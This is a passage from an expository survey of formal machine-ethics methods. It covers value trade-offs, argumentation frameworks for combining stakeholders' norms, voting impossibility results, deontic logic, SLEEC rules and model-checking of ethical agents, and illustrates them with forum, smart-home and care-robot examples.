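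The Stanford entry gives an example in which beating up an innocent man called Jerry is the only way to save five lives, and neither his right nor the five lives seem to outweigh the other. If each side had a single number, the two numbers would have to be equal, and one more life would break the tie. But many people who are torn about five lives are just as torn about six. In the forum case, learning that the forum also gives good advice about homework will probably not help a moderator who cannot decide whether to admit the applicant.

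Tucker's two weights pass this test at the first stage. Choosing either parent is comfortably permissible, and a slightly stronger bond with the father doesn't change that. Comparing the margins then removes this advantage, because any difference, however small, decides the choice. That may be acceptable in the custody case, since the judge must decide. But a report that gave only the final choice would hide that choosing the mother was also permissible.

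Ruth Chang proposes a different solution, in which options can be *on a par*, meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. A small improvement to one therefore need not make it better than the other. Parity explains the case of Jerry well, but it is less helpful in explaining the burning building, where saving the child is clearly better than watching, yet watching is permissible when those are the only two options. Tucker concludes in *Parity, moral options, and the weights of reasons* that parity cannot replace the distinction between two kinds of weight.

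### People trade values anyway

A natural reply to the objection is that people compare such values all the time. Most would say that killing one innocent person to save two is wrong, and the Stanford entry suggests that killing one to save a billion would presumably be permissible. Anyone who accepts both judgments is weighing a person's right not to be killed against the number of lives saved.

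In *Computing Apples and Oranges?*, Sahlgren and Laitinen present a more careful version of the reply, which they take from Chang. A company wants to hire an ethicist and cannot decide between Alex, a philosopher, and Connie, a computer scientist. Don is a much weaker philosopher than Alex. Connie is clearly better than Don, so she can be compared with at least one philosopher. A series of small improvements leads from Don to Alex, and it would be strange if one of these improvements made the comparison with Connie impossible.

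This is a convincing argument that the values can be compared, but a designer also needs to know the exchange rate between them, and the verdicts about killing only place it somewhere between two lives and a billion. *Incommensurability, Incomparability and Robotic Choices* also argues that apples and oranges can be compared, but warns that value does not rise in a straight line with the features that a robot can measure. A rate that is right for mild risks could therefore be wrong for severe ones. People who have to choose under pressure may also pick one option without believing that it outweighs the other, so their choices are weak evidence of any rate.

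### What to enter

Sahlgren and Laitinen set out three accounts of these hard comparisons. The accounts have different consequences for software that produces scores, and they lead to different advice about the patient who refuses medication.

| Account | Why neither option seems better | What the designer of the care robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminativism | People do not know enough. One option is better, or they are exactly equal. | Look for the correct exchange rate and report how uncertain it is. |
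| Parity | The options are on a par. | Allow the program to leave some pairs of actions unranked. |
| Clumpiness | The value comes in bands, and options in the same band are exactly equal. | Choose the bands. If 7 and 9 both count as "high", neither action is recommended. |

The parity account is the hardest to fit into existing software. If Alex publishes one more paper, the improved Alex is better than the original, but both may be on a par with Connie. Giving each candidate a single score cannot reproduce this pattern, because Connie's score would have to equal two different numbers. The clumpy account avoids the problem, but someone has to decide how wide the bands are, and a finer division would separate 7 from 9 again.

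A designer who cannot tell which account is correct can enter a range instead of a single rate. Suppose the clinic's staff agree only that a point of refusal is worth between half a point and two points of risk. For the patient with a refusal of 9, the refusal is then worth between 4.5 and 18 points of risk. A risk of 7 lies inside that range, so the program should make no recommendation and call a clinician. A risk of 3 lies below it, so the program can recommend respecting the refusal whatever the exact rate. Setting the ends of the range also requires moral judgement, but people who would never agree on a single rate may well agree on a range.

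Some decisions cannot wait for a clinician, so somebody must choose a rate. Sahlgren and Laitinen discuss two ways to choose when no fact settles the matter. One is to make a commitment and stand by it, and the other is to hand the choice to a fair political procedure. They also warn of "quasi-precision", the appearance of exactness that a score gives to a vague judgement. A configuration file that contains the line "k = 1" should therefore record who chose the number and when, so that the next engineer does not mistake it for a measurement.

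## Combining the views of several stakeholders

In the forum case so far, a single operator has ranked the values and set the weights. The applicant, the parents, the existing members and a regulator might each choose differently, but the software still has to admit or refuse the applicant. Researchers have built several systems that take input from all *stakeholders*, the people and bodies whose norms or values the software is meant to take into account. One system takes each stakeholder's norms, another the premises each person is willing to argue from, and a third a number for the strength of each person's reasons.

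### The house that detects marijuana

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) proposes an advisor named after Pinocchio's conscience. A device cannot consult its stakeholders each time it faces a moral question, so an engineer writes down a set of norms for each stakeholder in advance, and a program builds arguments from those norms.

In their example, a smart home that monitors air quality detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room, in a place where possession is illegal. The house can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The stakeholders are the family, the manufacturer and the legal system. There are five arguments:

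- A (parents): do not alert the police. Smoking marijuana is bad behaviour, so the parents should know about it, and once they know, the police need not. This serves health, responsibility and autonomy.
- B (law): alert the police, because a minor who smokes marijuana is breaking the law. This serves health and legality.
- C (manufacturer): do not alert the police, because the company should do good to its customers and so should not report them unless the law requires it. This serves the good of consumers and privacy.
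- D (child): if the marijuana is for a medical purpose, nobody should infer that smoking it is illegal.
- E (observation): the smoking is recreational.

E attacks D, D attacks B, and B is in mutual attack with both A and C. This is the forum case's graph with one argument added, and E is in the same position as the failed tests. Preferred semantics gives two extensions, {B, E} for calling the police and {A, C, E} for not calling them.

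To choose between the extensions, Liao and colleagues rank the values in the order legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good of consumers, health. But an extension carries all the values of its arguments, so the program has to compare {legality, health} with {responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good of consumers, health}. It needs a rule that lifts the ranking from single values to sets, and the paper considers two:

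- *Democratic:* X is at least as good as Y if, for every value in Y, X contains a value that ranks at least as high.
- *Elitist:* X is at least as good as Y if Y contains some value that ranks no higher than any value in X.

When the ranking covers all the values, the democratic rule amounts to comparing the highest value in each set, and the elitist rule to comparing the lowest. Under the democratic rule, {B, E} wins because it contains legality, and the house calls the police. Under the elitist rule, the sets tie because health is the lowest value in both. The word "democratic" is a little misleading, since a set that contains the top value wins however many values the other set contains.

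The tie under the elitist rule depends on which values are attached to each norm. The parents' first norm carries the value of health. Without it, the lowest value in their extension would be the good of consumers, which ranks above health, so the house would not call the police. If health had been left off the legal norms instead, the house would call the police. A stakeholder can therefore do better under the elitist rule by attaching fewer values to its norms. Under the democratic rule, parents who know that legality ranks first can turn a defeat into a tie by adding it to their own norm, on the grounds that the law makes them responsible for their children.

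Liao and colleagues also worry that if the manufacturer and the legal system submit their norms first, a user who reads them before writing their own may have an unfair advantage. An operator could reduce this problem by collecting every submission before sharing any of them, although a stakeholder who knows the ranking could still choose labels to suit it.

### Resolving a dilemma in stages

The later version of the advisor does without a ranking of values. Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, first let the program work out what each stakeholder's norms recommend separately. If the recommendations conflict, the program has three remedies, which it tries in order:

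1. It puts all the stakeholders' arguments into one graph, so that they can attack one another.
2. It merges the norms, so that it can build new arguments from norms that different stakeholders supplied.
3. It applies priority norms, which state whose norms prevail in which circumstances.

The program can stop as soon as no conflicting obligations remain. The paper's running example is a smart speaker that records its users and picks up evidence of a grave danger to society. The stakeholders supply these norms:

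| Stakeholder | Norms |
|---|---|
| Law | A manufacturer's device should comply with the law. A company doing business in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. |
| Household | A device that collects data should protect its users' privacy. A device that detects a grave danger should report it. |
| Manufacturer | A device that detects a grave danger should collect data without permission. Being registered in Norway counts as doing business there. |

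Taken separately, the legal norms lead to a recommendation to comply with the law, the household's norms to protect privacy, and the manufacturer's norms to collect data without permission. Each of these recommendations conflicts with the other two. The household's two norms also conflict with each other, and in this encoding the privacy norm defeats the reporting norm.

The first remedy gives two preferred extensions. In one, the speaker collects data without permission and reports the danger, and in the other it protects privacy. The paper lists the conflicts involving compliance with the law as solved, but they disappear only because neither extension contains the duty to comply. The encoding includes an attack from "collect data without permission" to "comply with the law" and none in the other direction, so the legal argument cannot defend itself.

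The second remedy makes the conflict worse in this example. The program now combines the manufacturer's norm about registration with the legal norm about the GDPR to derive a duty to comply with the GDPR, which it could not derive from either stakeholder's norms alone. This new argument attacks the collection of data without permission, so the duty to comply with the law returns to one of the extensions. There are now three preferred extensions, and the number of conflicting pairs of obligations rises from two to five.

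Merging norms works better in a variation on the example. Liao and colleagues replace the GDPR norm with a legal permission for companies in Norway not to protect users' privacy. In their system, a permission is an exception that overrides an obligation. Once the manufacturer's norm establishes that the company does business in Norway, the permission applies. A single extension then remains, in which the speaker complies with the law and reports the danger. Merging can therefore help when one stakeholder has the information that triggers another's exception.

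In the original example, the program has to go on to the third remedy. Under the priority norms, the law prevails over the manufacturer when a device collects data. The law also prevails over the household when there is a grave danger; otherwise the household prevails. The speaker therefore complies with the law and the GDPR and reports the danger. The duty to report came from the household's own norms, even though the household has lost to the law. The duty succeeds because the legal argument now defeats the privacy argument that had been defeating the duty.

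A priority between two stakeholders covers every obligation on which they disagree, so it can settle more disputes than intended. Suppose the forum's operator writes the priority norm "if the block leaks, the parents' norms prevail over the applicant's". This settles the conflict between A and R in favour of refusal. But if the parents also want the forum to tell them that their child applied, and the applicant wants the application kept confidential, the parents win that dispute too, although it has nothing to do with the leak. An operator who ranked values instead could put protection above inclusion without also deciding about confidentiality.

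Priority norms may also fail to settle a case. For such cases, Liao and colleagues consider leaving the device free to choose, or passing on the obligations from a largest possible group of non-conflicting extensions, but do not say definitively which to prefer.

### Accepting only what everyone accepts

In value-based reasoning frameworks, a person's values determine which premises that person will argue from. In Wallner, Wyner and Zurek's *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+*, each person sets a limit for every value and rates each proposition under every value. A proposition passes a person's filter if each of its ratings is at least the limit for that value. In one of the paper's examples, the first person has limits of 2 and 1 and rates a proposition 3 and 2, so it passes. The second person has limits of 1 and 3 and rates the same proposition 2 and 2, so it fails on the second value.

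When a premise fails for a person, the program removes it from that person's knowledge base, adds its negation, and removes the defeasible rules that depend on it. Each person therefore has a separate argumentation framework. The program computes the grounded extension of each framework, and the group accepts the arguments that belong to every extension.

The group cannot easily impose anything on a member, because it accepts no argument that the member's own framework rejects. Members can also keep their values private. However, the group often reaches no verdict. Grounded semantics is cautious, so a member who is torn contributes little. If a premise conflicts with even one value of one member, the whole group loses it, and adding members can shrink the set of shared arguments but never enlarge it.

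The group can also fail to accept a conclusion that everyone shares, because the program compares whole arguments, including their premises, rather than just conclusions. Suppose the applicant will not argue from the premise that strangers are a danger, and the parents will not argue from the premise that their child needs support. Both want a moderator to read the file, the applicant because of the need for support and the parents because of the danger from strangers. These are different arguments, and neither belongs to both extensions, so the group accepts nothing about a moderator even though everyone wants one.

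An example from Wallner and colleagues shows the opposite fault. Two people both accept a statement *d*. They also both reject an objection to it, but for incompatible reasons. The group accepts *d* because it belongs to both extensions, but it has no shared answer to the objection. The set {*d*} is conflict-free but not admissible, since it does not defend *d* against the objection. Wallner and colleagues point out that people do sometimes agree on a claim while disagreeing about why. Such agreement is often useful, but the group could not explain its decision to somebody who raised the objection.

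Marcos-Vidal and colleagues think the method is too conservative for moral questions. They imagine a self-driving car that must either run over a pedestrian or turn and scratch its bodywork. The pedestrian has a very strong reason for turning and the car's owner has a weak reason against it, yet the method may support neither action. The ratings are used only to decide whether a premise passes the filter. After that, a reason whose premise barely passed can block one whose premise was rated far above the limit.

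The filter can also remove facts. If the designer enters the failed tests as an ordinary premise, a manager who rates that premise as bad for the forum's reputation will argue from the premise that the tests did not fail. This is the wishful thinking that Bench-Capon's rule about truth was meant to exclude. Wallner and colleagues exempt axioms from the filter, so a designer can protect the test results by making them axioms, but then nobody can dispute them.

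### Comparing the strongest reasons

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues put everyone's reasons into one framework and compare their strength. Their *contractualist argumentation framework* follows the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon, for whom an action is permissible if people can justify it to one another by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A reason for rejecting a principle must be personal (it concerns someone's own interests), individual (people cannot add their complaints together) and generic (anyone in a similar position could raise it).

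In the example of the home assistant that knows about a secret cigarette, the smoker and the partner each rate how strongly the disclosure bears on each value:

| Value | Smoker's rating | Partner's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

Only ratings of at least 2 count, so the partner's concern for privacy is ignored. The smoker's rating for autonomy is high enough to count but supports no conclusion, because the autonomy rule applies only to the person who would receive the information. That leaves the smoker's privacy, rated 3, as an argument against disclosure and the partner's autonomy, rated 2, as an argument for it. An attack succeeds unless the attacker is weaker than its target. The privacy argument therefore defeats the autonomy argument and is not defeated in return, so the assistant keeps the secret.

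Because reasons are compared individually, five members of the household who each had a reason of strength 2 to know about the cigarette would still lose to the smoker. This protects one person with a serious complaint from being outweighed by many people with minor ones. It also means the number of people affected never matters, which is harder to accept when the complaints are nearly equal.

The ratings come from the people whose dispute they settle. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues concede that people could manipulate their ratings and so control which arguments win. Their rule for defeats shows how little it would take. Suppose that the smoker reports 3 and the partner exaggerates:

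| Partner's reported rating for autonomy | Successful attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Privacy defeats autonomy | The secret is safe |
| 3 | Each defeats the other | No verdict |
| 4 | Autonomy defeats privacy | The assistant discloses the secret |

The partner's real interest in knowing is the same in every row. The smoker can respond by reporting 5, and if the scale has a maximum, both will probably end up reporting it and tie, which gives no verdict. A tie favours the smoker, because the assistant then does nothing and the secret is kept.

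Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect that in practice designers would usually assign the weights or infer them from context. That would stop people from exaggerating, but it would also give the decision to the designer. It may still fit Scanlon's theory better than personal ratings do. If a reason must be one that anyone in the position could raise, its weight should arguably depend on the position, such as being the person whose secret would come out, and not on how strongly a particular smoker feels. A standard weight could be too low for someone in an unusual situation, such as a smoker with a violent partner, unless the designer treats that as a separate position.

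### Why voting on arguments fails

Voting might be a simpler way to combine views. *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* (Awad, Booth and colleagues, 2014) studies groups whose members all see the same graph and each label every argument "in", "out" or "undecided". Each member's labels must form a *complete labelling*, in which an argument is "in" exactly when all its attackers are "out", and "out" exactly when at least one attacker is "in". The simplest rule gives each argument the label that most members chose for it.

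Suppose three moderators consider an application that faces two objections: strangers may contact the applicant, and members give harmful advice. Either objection would defeat the case for admission. Each objection and its reply attack each other, so a reasonable moderator can accept or reject the objection.

| | Strangers | Harmful advice | Admit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator 1 | in | out | out |
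| Moderator 2 | out | in | out |
| Moderator 3 | out | out | in |
| Majority | out | out | out |

Each moderator is consistent, but the group contradicts itself by refusing the applicant after rejecting both reasons for refusal. Nobody could honestly explain that decision. Awad and colleagues describe their counterexample to the voting rule as a variant of the *discursive dilemma*, a paradox in which a group's votes on connected questions contradict one another.

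Another voting rule might avoid the problem, so they ask what any rule could achieve. They consider these conditions, among others:

- *Universal domain:* the rule gives a result for every combination of complete labellings.
- *Collective rationality:* the result is itself a complete labelling.
- *Anonymity:* it makes no difference which member submitted which labelling.
- *Unanimity:* if all the members submit the same labelling, that labelling is the result.
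- *Weak systematicity:* the group's label for an argument depends only on the members' labels for that argument, and the rule works the same way for every argument.

Awad and colleagues prove that for some graphs and any even number of members, no rule satisfies all five. The proof uses a graph from the forum case, in which A and R attack each other and both attack N, the argument that nobody has a stake in the application. Suppose half the moderators accept A and reject R, and the other half do the reverse. All of them reject N.

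1. N must be out. The rule would have to label it "out" if everyone submitted the same labelling with N out, and by weak systematicity only the votes on N matter.
2. A and R must receive the same label, because each has half its votes for "in" and half for "out", and it makes no difference who cast them.
3. N can be out only if one of its attackers is in. So A or R is in, and by step 2 both are.
4. A and R attack each other, so they cannot both be in.

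A designer might try to avoid this problem by labelling every tied argument "undecided". This rule is anonymous and treats all arguments alike, but here it leaves A and R undecided and N out, with no accepted argument to explain why.

*Strong systematicity* requires a rule to treat the three labels alike, as well as the arguments. If the number of members is divisible by three, then for some graphs no rule can combine this with universal domain and anonymity. If a third of the members choose each label for some argument, and everyone then switches from "in" to "out", from "out" to "undecided" or from "undecided" to "in", strong systematicity requires the result to change in the same way. But each label still has a third of the votes, so anonymity requires the result to stay the same. A tie-breaking rule therefore has to favour either a person, as when the chair decides, or an answer, as when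 the forum refuses whenever the vote is tied.

### What each design gives up

The systems described earlier do not ask stakeholders to label arguments, so these theorems do not apply to them directly. The theorems' conditions are still useful for comparing the systems, since each system avoids the deadlock by dropping a requirement similar to one of them.

| Design | What it gives up | How |
|---|---|---|
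| Jiminy, 2019 | Systematicity | An argument's success depends on the rank of the values attached to it. |
| Jiminy, 2023, at the last stage | Anonymity | The priority norms name the stakeholders who prevail. |
| Wallner and colleagues | Collective rationality | The shared arguments may be unable to defend themselves. |
| Marcos-Vidal and colleagues | Systematicity | The fate of the privacy argument depends on the partner's rating for autonomy. |

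Of these losses, I expect the loss of anonymity to cause the most resentment, because the stakeholders who lose can see that the system ranked them below somebody else. But giving up anonymity can be the right choice when one stakeholder has legitimate authority over the question, as a court does over the meaning of a law.

Another option is to hold a vote and then repair its result. *Pareto Optimality and Strategy Proofness in Group Argument Evaluation (Extended Version)* (Awad, Caminada and colleagues, 2016) examines rules under which the group never accepts an argument that a member rejects, or rejects one that a member accepts. Such rules suit juries and other bodies whose members share responsibility for the outcome. The *sceptical* rule keeps a label of "in" or "out" only if every member chose it, and marks every other argument undecided. It then withdraws any label that the remaining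 labels cannot justify. The *credulous* rule keeps a label if at least one member chose it and nobody chose the opposite, and then makes the same repair.

When the moderators split evenly between A and R, the sceptical rule leaves N undecided, as grounded semantics did. It also leaves M, the argument that a moderator should read the file, undecided, so the group does not accept M even though every moderator wanted it. The credulous rule does no better here, but it does let the group accept A when one moderator accepts A and all the others are undecided between A and R.

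Most of these rules give members a reason to lie about their views. However, Awad and colleagues prove that under the sceptical rule, a lie that helps the liar never hurts anyone else. Suppose that one moderator accepts A, another accepts R, and each wants the group's labels to differ from their own on as few arguments as possible. If both are honest, A, R, N and M are all undecided, which differs from each moderator's view on four arguments. If the first moderator pretends to accept R, the group accepts R and M and rejects A and N. This differs from the first moderator's real view on only two arguments, and from the second's on none. The first moderator concedes because they would rather lose on admission than leave everything undecided. By contrast, the partner who reports a 4 to learn about the cigarette gains at the smoker's expense. The incentive to concede also depends on how people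 measure disagreement. If the first moderator regards "undecided" as halfway between "in" and "out", they gain nothing by lying.

### Who chooses the stakeholders and breaks the ties

All these methods start with a list of stakeholders, but adding one has a different effect in each. In the framework of Wallner and colleagues, a new member adds a filter, which can only reduce what the group accepts. In the contractualist framework, a new person changes the verdict only by bringing a reason strong enough to affect the contest among the existing reasons. In the Jiminy advisor, a new stakeholder brings norms, and the designer may have to rank that stakeholder against each of the others. The number of pairs rises from three with three stakeholders to forty-five with ten, and the ranking of a pair may differ from one situation to the next.

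Liao and colleagues start from the principle that the people and institutions affected by a system's moral behaviour should have a say in it. This is reasonable, but it does not settle whom to include. The forum's decision affects the applicant, the parents and the current members, and perhaps a school or a doctor. It is not obvious that the parents should be included, since a 15-year-old may want support because of something happening at home. Somebody has to judge whose interests are serious enough to count, and this judgement is already part of the moral question.

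Grouping people into one stakeholder can also leave out some of their interests. In the marijuana example, the parents and the teenager form a single stakeholder, "the family". The parents supply three norms, and the teenager supplies one claim about medical use, which an observation defeats. No norm covers the teenager's own interest in privacy or in avoiding a criminal record. The closest is the manufacturer's norm about doing good to customers. A 15-year-old applicant to the forum would be in a similar position, because an adult would almost certainly write the norms representing applicants.

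The tie-breaking rule gives even more power to whoever writes it. In the 2019 paper, Liao and colleagues expect certification authorities to provide the ranking of values when they approve a system for sale, but suggest that users could set it where a malfunction would do little harm. They class a smart home as less critical than an aircraft's autopilot. If the parents set the ranking and put responsibility above legality, the democratic rule selects {A, C, E} and the house does not call the police. Many people would welcome that result, but the parents would have settled a dispute in which they were involved. Liao and colleagues also suggest that another layer of argument may be needed to settle the ranking, but that layer could end in deadlock too, as arguments about preferences can in Modgil's extended frameworks.

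In the 2023 version, Liao and colleagues assume that the priority norms are given and say that the source of these norms depends on the domain. Priorities often depend on a classification, such as whether a situation counts as life-threatening. As a safeguard, a stakeholder cannot gain priority from a classification that another stakeholder's argument has defeated. But a classification takes effect if nobody contests it, so a person missing from the list of stakeholders also loses the chance to object to it.

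The company selling a commercial system would probably choose the stakeholders, pay the engineers who write their norms, and install the priority norms, and it would also be a stakeholder itself. An outside body could take over some of these tasks. It would be most useful for setting the priority norms, because these decide the cases that the other methods leave open. The company could also publish the list of stakeholders and the priorities before the system goes on sale, so that people who are left out or always ranked last can complain before the system decides against them.

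## Other formal methods for conflicting duties

When principles conflict and no fact decides between them, all the argumentation systems described so far need someone to supply a ranking, a weight or a default. Engineers also have formal methods that use no arguments or attacks. Applying these to the forum case helps show which difficulties come from argumentation and which come from the conflict itself.

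### Two obligations in deontic logic

Deontic logic adds an operator O to ordinary logic, so that O(admit) means that the forum ought to admit the applicant. The standard version adds three principles to classical logic:

1. Every logical truth is obligatory.
2. If O(p → q) and O(p), then O(q).
3. If O(p), then it is not the case that O(¬p).

Suppose the operator's commitment to inclusion gives O(admit) and the commitment to protection gives O(¬admit). By the third principle, O(admit) rules out O(¬admit), so the two duties contradict each other. The program can then derive any statement, as it could when the programmer wrote the principles in classical logic.

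Dropping the third principle removes the contradiction but gives the program a duty to do everything. The statement "admit → (¬admit → delete every account)" is a logical truth, so by the first principle it is obligatory. Applying the second principle twice, with O(admit) and then O(¬admit), gives O(delete every account). The same derivation works for any other action. This result is implausible, since a person who carelessly makes two incompatible promises does not acquire a duty to do everything.

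Deontic logic fixes the moderator rule that went wrong in ASPIC+. If the operator writes "admit, minor → O(moderator on duty)", a missing moderator violates the obligation but is not a reason to refuse the applicant.

To handle conflicts, logicians usually make the rules defeasible:

- need ⇒ O(admit)
- minor, exposed ⇒ O(¬admit)

In a typical system, the program derives an obligation from a rule if the rule's conditions hold and it has priority over every applicable rule that requires the opposite. If the operator gives priority to the protection rule, the program derives O(¬admit) but not O(admit), so no contradiction arises. If neither rule has priority, a cautious system derives neither obligation. Other systems keep both obligations but do not let the program combine them into a duty to do the impossible. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson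 and colleagues, 2022) notes, citing the philosopher John Horty, that some models of defeasible reasoning permit irresolvable dilemmas and others do not.

A simpler way to tolerate conflict is to weaken the connection between obligation and prohibition. Pardo, van der Torre and Yu, in *Advanced Intelligent Systems and Reasoning*, describe a system by Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre that treats "admitting is obligatory" and "admitting is forbidden" as independent statements, which can both hold under certain conditions. The system uses answer set programming, in which a solver searches for sets of statements that satisfy a list of rules. Adding the obligations does not increase the computational complexity.

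These results closely match those of argumentation. A priority plays the same role as a preference between arguments. The cautious system concludes in favor of neither duty, as grounded semantics does, and a system that keeps both duties resembles preferred semantics, which produces two extensions here.

### Rules with "unless"

Townsend and colleagues want rules that lawyers, carers and users can help to write. They call them SLEEC rules, because the principles behind them are social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural. Their method has five stages:

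1. List the principles that matter where the system will operate.
2. Find a practical stand-in for each principle, such as asking for consent as a stand-in for autonomy, and match it to something the system can do. Write preliminary rules.
3. Look for principles that each rule might threaten.
4. Identify the conflicts and decide which principle matters more in that context.
5. Add exceptions to the rule, then return to the third stage to see whether they cause new problems.

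One example is a robot that helps people dress. The preliminary rule is that the robot should open the curtains when the user tells it to. This respects autonomy but threatens privacy, so the stakeholders add an exception. If the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. But being overruled might upset the user, so the stakeholders add another exception. If the user is highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains anyway.

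Townsend and colleagues start from Ross's list of duties and deliberately do not rank it, but each exception is a small ranking for one kind of situation. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* similarly describes these exceptions as ways to prioritise or limit principles according to context.

The forum case looks like this as a SLEEC rule:

- When an applicant needs support, admit,
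- unless the applicant is a minor, in which case refuse,
- unless the forum blocks private messages to minors, in which case admit,
- unless the block has failed in tests, in which case refuse.

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, show how to translate such rules into classical logic. Under their translation, the forum rule becomes four statements:

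- need, not minor → admit
- need, minor, no block → refuse
- need, minor, block, not failed → admit
- need, minor, block, failed → refuse

The conditions never overlap, so the program always has exactly one instruction for an applicant in need. The rule avoids the deadlock that the same facts produced in the argument graph because its second clause lets danger override need and no clause lets need override danger. The rule's author ranked protection first, perhaps without noticing. An author who does not want to decide can leave out the last response, but then the rule requires nothing when the tests fail, and the outcome again depends on the default action.

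One advantage of the SLEEC format is that a response can include what is still owed after a duty is overridden, which the labels "in" and "out" could not express. The dressing robot explains itself when it overrides the user, and a forum's rule could admit someone despite a danger and, in the same clause, assign a moderator to watch over them.

"Unless" is also easy to misread. Troquard and colleagues use the example "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". Many people would infer that she will not attend if she is in Rome, but the speaker could add without contradiction that she may join remotely. Troquard and colleagues therefore follow the philosopher W. V. O. Quine in reading "p unless q" as "if not q, then p". This reading leaves open what happens if q is true, so an "in which case" clause is needed to specify it.

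A chain of exceptions can also be read in two ways. In the translation above, each exception matters only if all the earlier conditions hold, so the failed tests affect only minors. Troquard and colleagues mention another possible bracketing, in which the last exception that holds overrides everything before it, so the forum would refuse a 40-year-old because a block designed for minors had failed. The rule language that Calinescu and colleagues describe seems closer to this second reading, because the agent follows the "outermost" exception. A designer who uses it should repeat "minor" in each later condition. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) also objects to the Quinean reading, on the grounds that it leads to inconsistencies when several clauses are joined.

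### Checking a set of rules

Real systems have many rules, and individually sensible rules may conflict. Translating them into logic does not necessarily expose the conflict. Troquard and colleagues use separate variables for the duty to open the curtains and the duty not to open them, so a solver can derive both without finding a contradiction, unless someone adds a statement that the two are incompatible. They also prove that deciding whether a set of rules implies a given obligation is coNP-complete, as is sceptical acceptance under stable semantics.

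Calinescu and colleagues describe two tools that look for such problems. SLEEC-TK translates rules into a mathematical language for processes that unfold over time and compares them in pairs. It reports pairs that an agent cannot always obey together and rules that another rule makes redundant. LEGOS-SLEEC examines the whole set of rules. If someone has listed the harms to prevent and the functions the system must be able to perform, it also finds rules that fail to prevent those harms or that block those functions.

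Their example is a care robot with these two rules:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When the user is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the user does not assent, in which case do not call within four minutes.

Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The robot must call by the third minute but is not allowed to call until after the fourth. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which always leaves time to respond to the alarm. This removes the conflict, but it also lets the robot override a refusal after a minute even when there is no fire. An exception for smoke would remove the conflict and restrict the user's autonomy less. The tool can show that the two rules conflict, but people have to decide which one to relax, and by how much.

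LEGOS-SLEEC finds a different fault in the second rule. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would never call for help when somebody has passed out. Calinescu and colleagues therefore limit the ban to responsive users, so the robot must be able to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise a reply. The fault is easy to miss because the original rule reads like a reasonable statement of respect for autonomy. The tool can find it only because someone has specified that the robot must be able to help an unresponsive person.

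Another check compares the rules with a model of the robot's design. In one candidate design, the robot finishes fetching ingredients before it responds to a fall. The checker produces a sequence of events in which the robot takes five minutes to call for help, one minute more than the rule allows. The argumentation frameworks described so far do not represent time, so they could not express this fault without an extension.

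### Proving that an agent follows its ranking

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) describe ETHAN, an agent whose ethical choices a computer can verify. Its designers assume that testing or verification has already made its normal behaviour acceptable. In an emergency, a separate planner proposes several plans and labels each with the principles it would violate. ETHAN then uses an *ethical policy* to choose among them.

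Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, define a policy as a finite set of principles and an order that ranks violations by gravity. Two principles may be equally grave, but the policy cannot leave any pair unranked. The agent favours plans that violate fewer and less serious principles. In one example, where an uncrewed aircraft has to make an emergency landing, harming people is the gravest violation, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property.

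| Possible landing site | Principle at risk |
|---|---|
| Empty field | None |
| Empty public road | Do not damage property |
| Field with overhead power lines | Do not damage property |
| Field with people in it | Do not harm people |

Dennis and Fisher used a model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a system to see whether a stated property always holds. They checked every combination of available landing sites and found, for example, that the aircraft landed on the road only if no empty field was available. Their checker works on the code the agent will actually run, as *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) explains. Because the checking happens beforehand, it does not slow the agent down.

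*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) states the main property proved: if ETHAN selects a plan that violates a principle, it does so only because all the other available options were worse. (For the road and the power lines, which violate the same principle, "no better" would be more accurate.) This is a stronger guarantee than a thousand successful test flights, since it covers every case in the model. But it depends on three things that the proof does not cover:

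- **The labels.** Dennis and colleagues prove that the agent picks the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the cameras miss the people in a field, the agent may land on them without violating the theorem.
- **The plans.** The agent chooses the best option it receives, even if the planner has overlooked a better one.
- **The ranking.** A checker can verify obedience to a bad policy as easily as to a good one.

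In the forum case, the available plans are to admit the applicant, which risks violating protection, or to refuse, which violates inclusion. If the policy ranks violating protection as worse, a model checker can prove that the software never admits the applicant when it can refuse. If the ranking is reversed, the checker can prove that the software never refuses when it can admit. If the policy ranks the two violations equally, the plans tie, but any further small violation by one plan would break the tie, as with a single numerical weight.

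Dennis and Fisher also show why stakeholders' approval of the encoded principles is not enough. They encoded the doctrine of double effect for a smart home. The doctrine can permit an action with both good and bad effects only if the bad effect is not the means to the good one. The house was meant to turn on the lights and evacuate people when a fire broke out at night. The designers gave safety a value of 10, and having the lights on a value of −1 because it uses electricity. People needed the lights on to see their way out, so the house classified having them on as a bad means to a good end and would not evacuate anyone.

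The simplified model they print also breaks the doctrine's condition that no intended consequence may be negative, because it counts the lights being on as both negative and an intended consequence of switching them on. The system's designers could not agree on a satisfactory fix. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate side effect of the lights being on, which would satisfy both conditions. They recommend testing such systems on scenarios where the right answer is clear. For example, the system should always try to evacuate a house that is on fire, whatever the time of day.

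### A laboratory for rival theories

All these methods commit the designer to one logic, whereas LogiKEy, which Pardo and colleagues describe, is a framework for comparing several. Its bottom layer contains logics, its middle layer contains ethical or legal theories written in those logics, and its top layer contains particular cases. An engineer writes all three layers in higher-order logic, a language expressive enough to define other logics within it. Existing theorem provers, such as Isabelle/HOL and Leo-III, can then derive consequences, and model finders can search for a situation in which all the assumptions are true.

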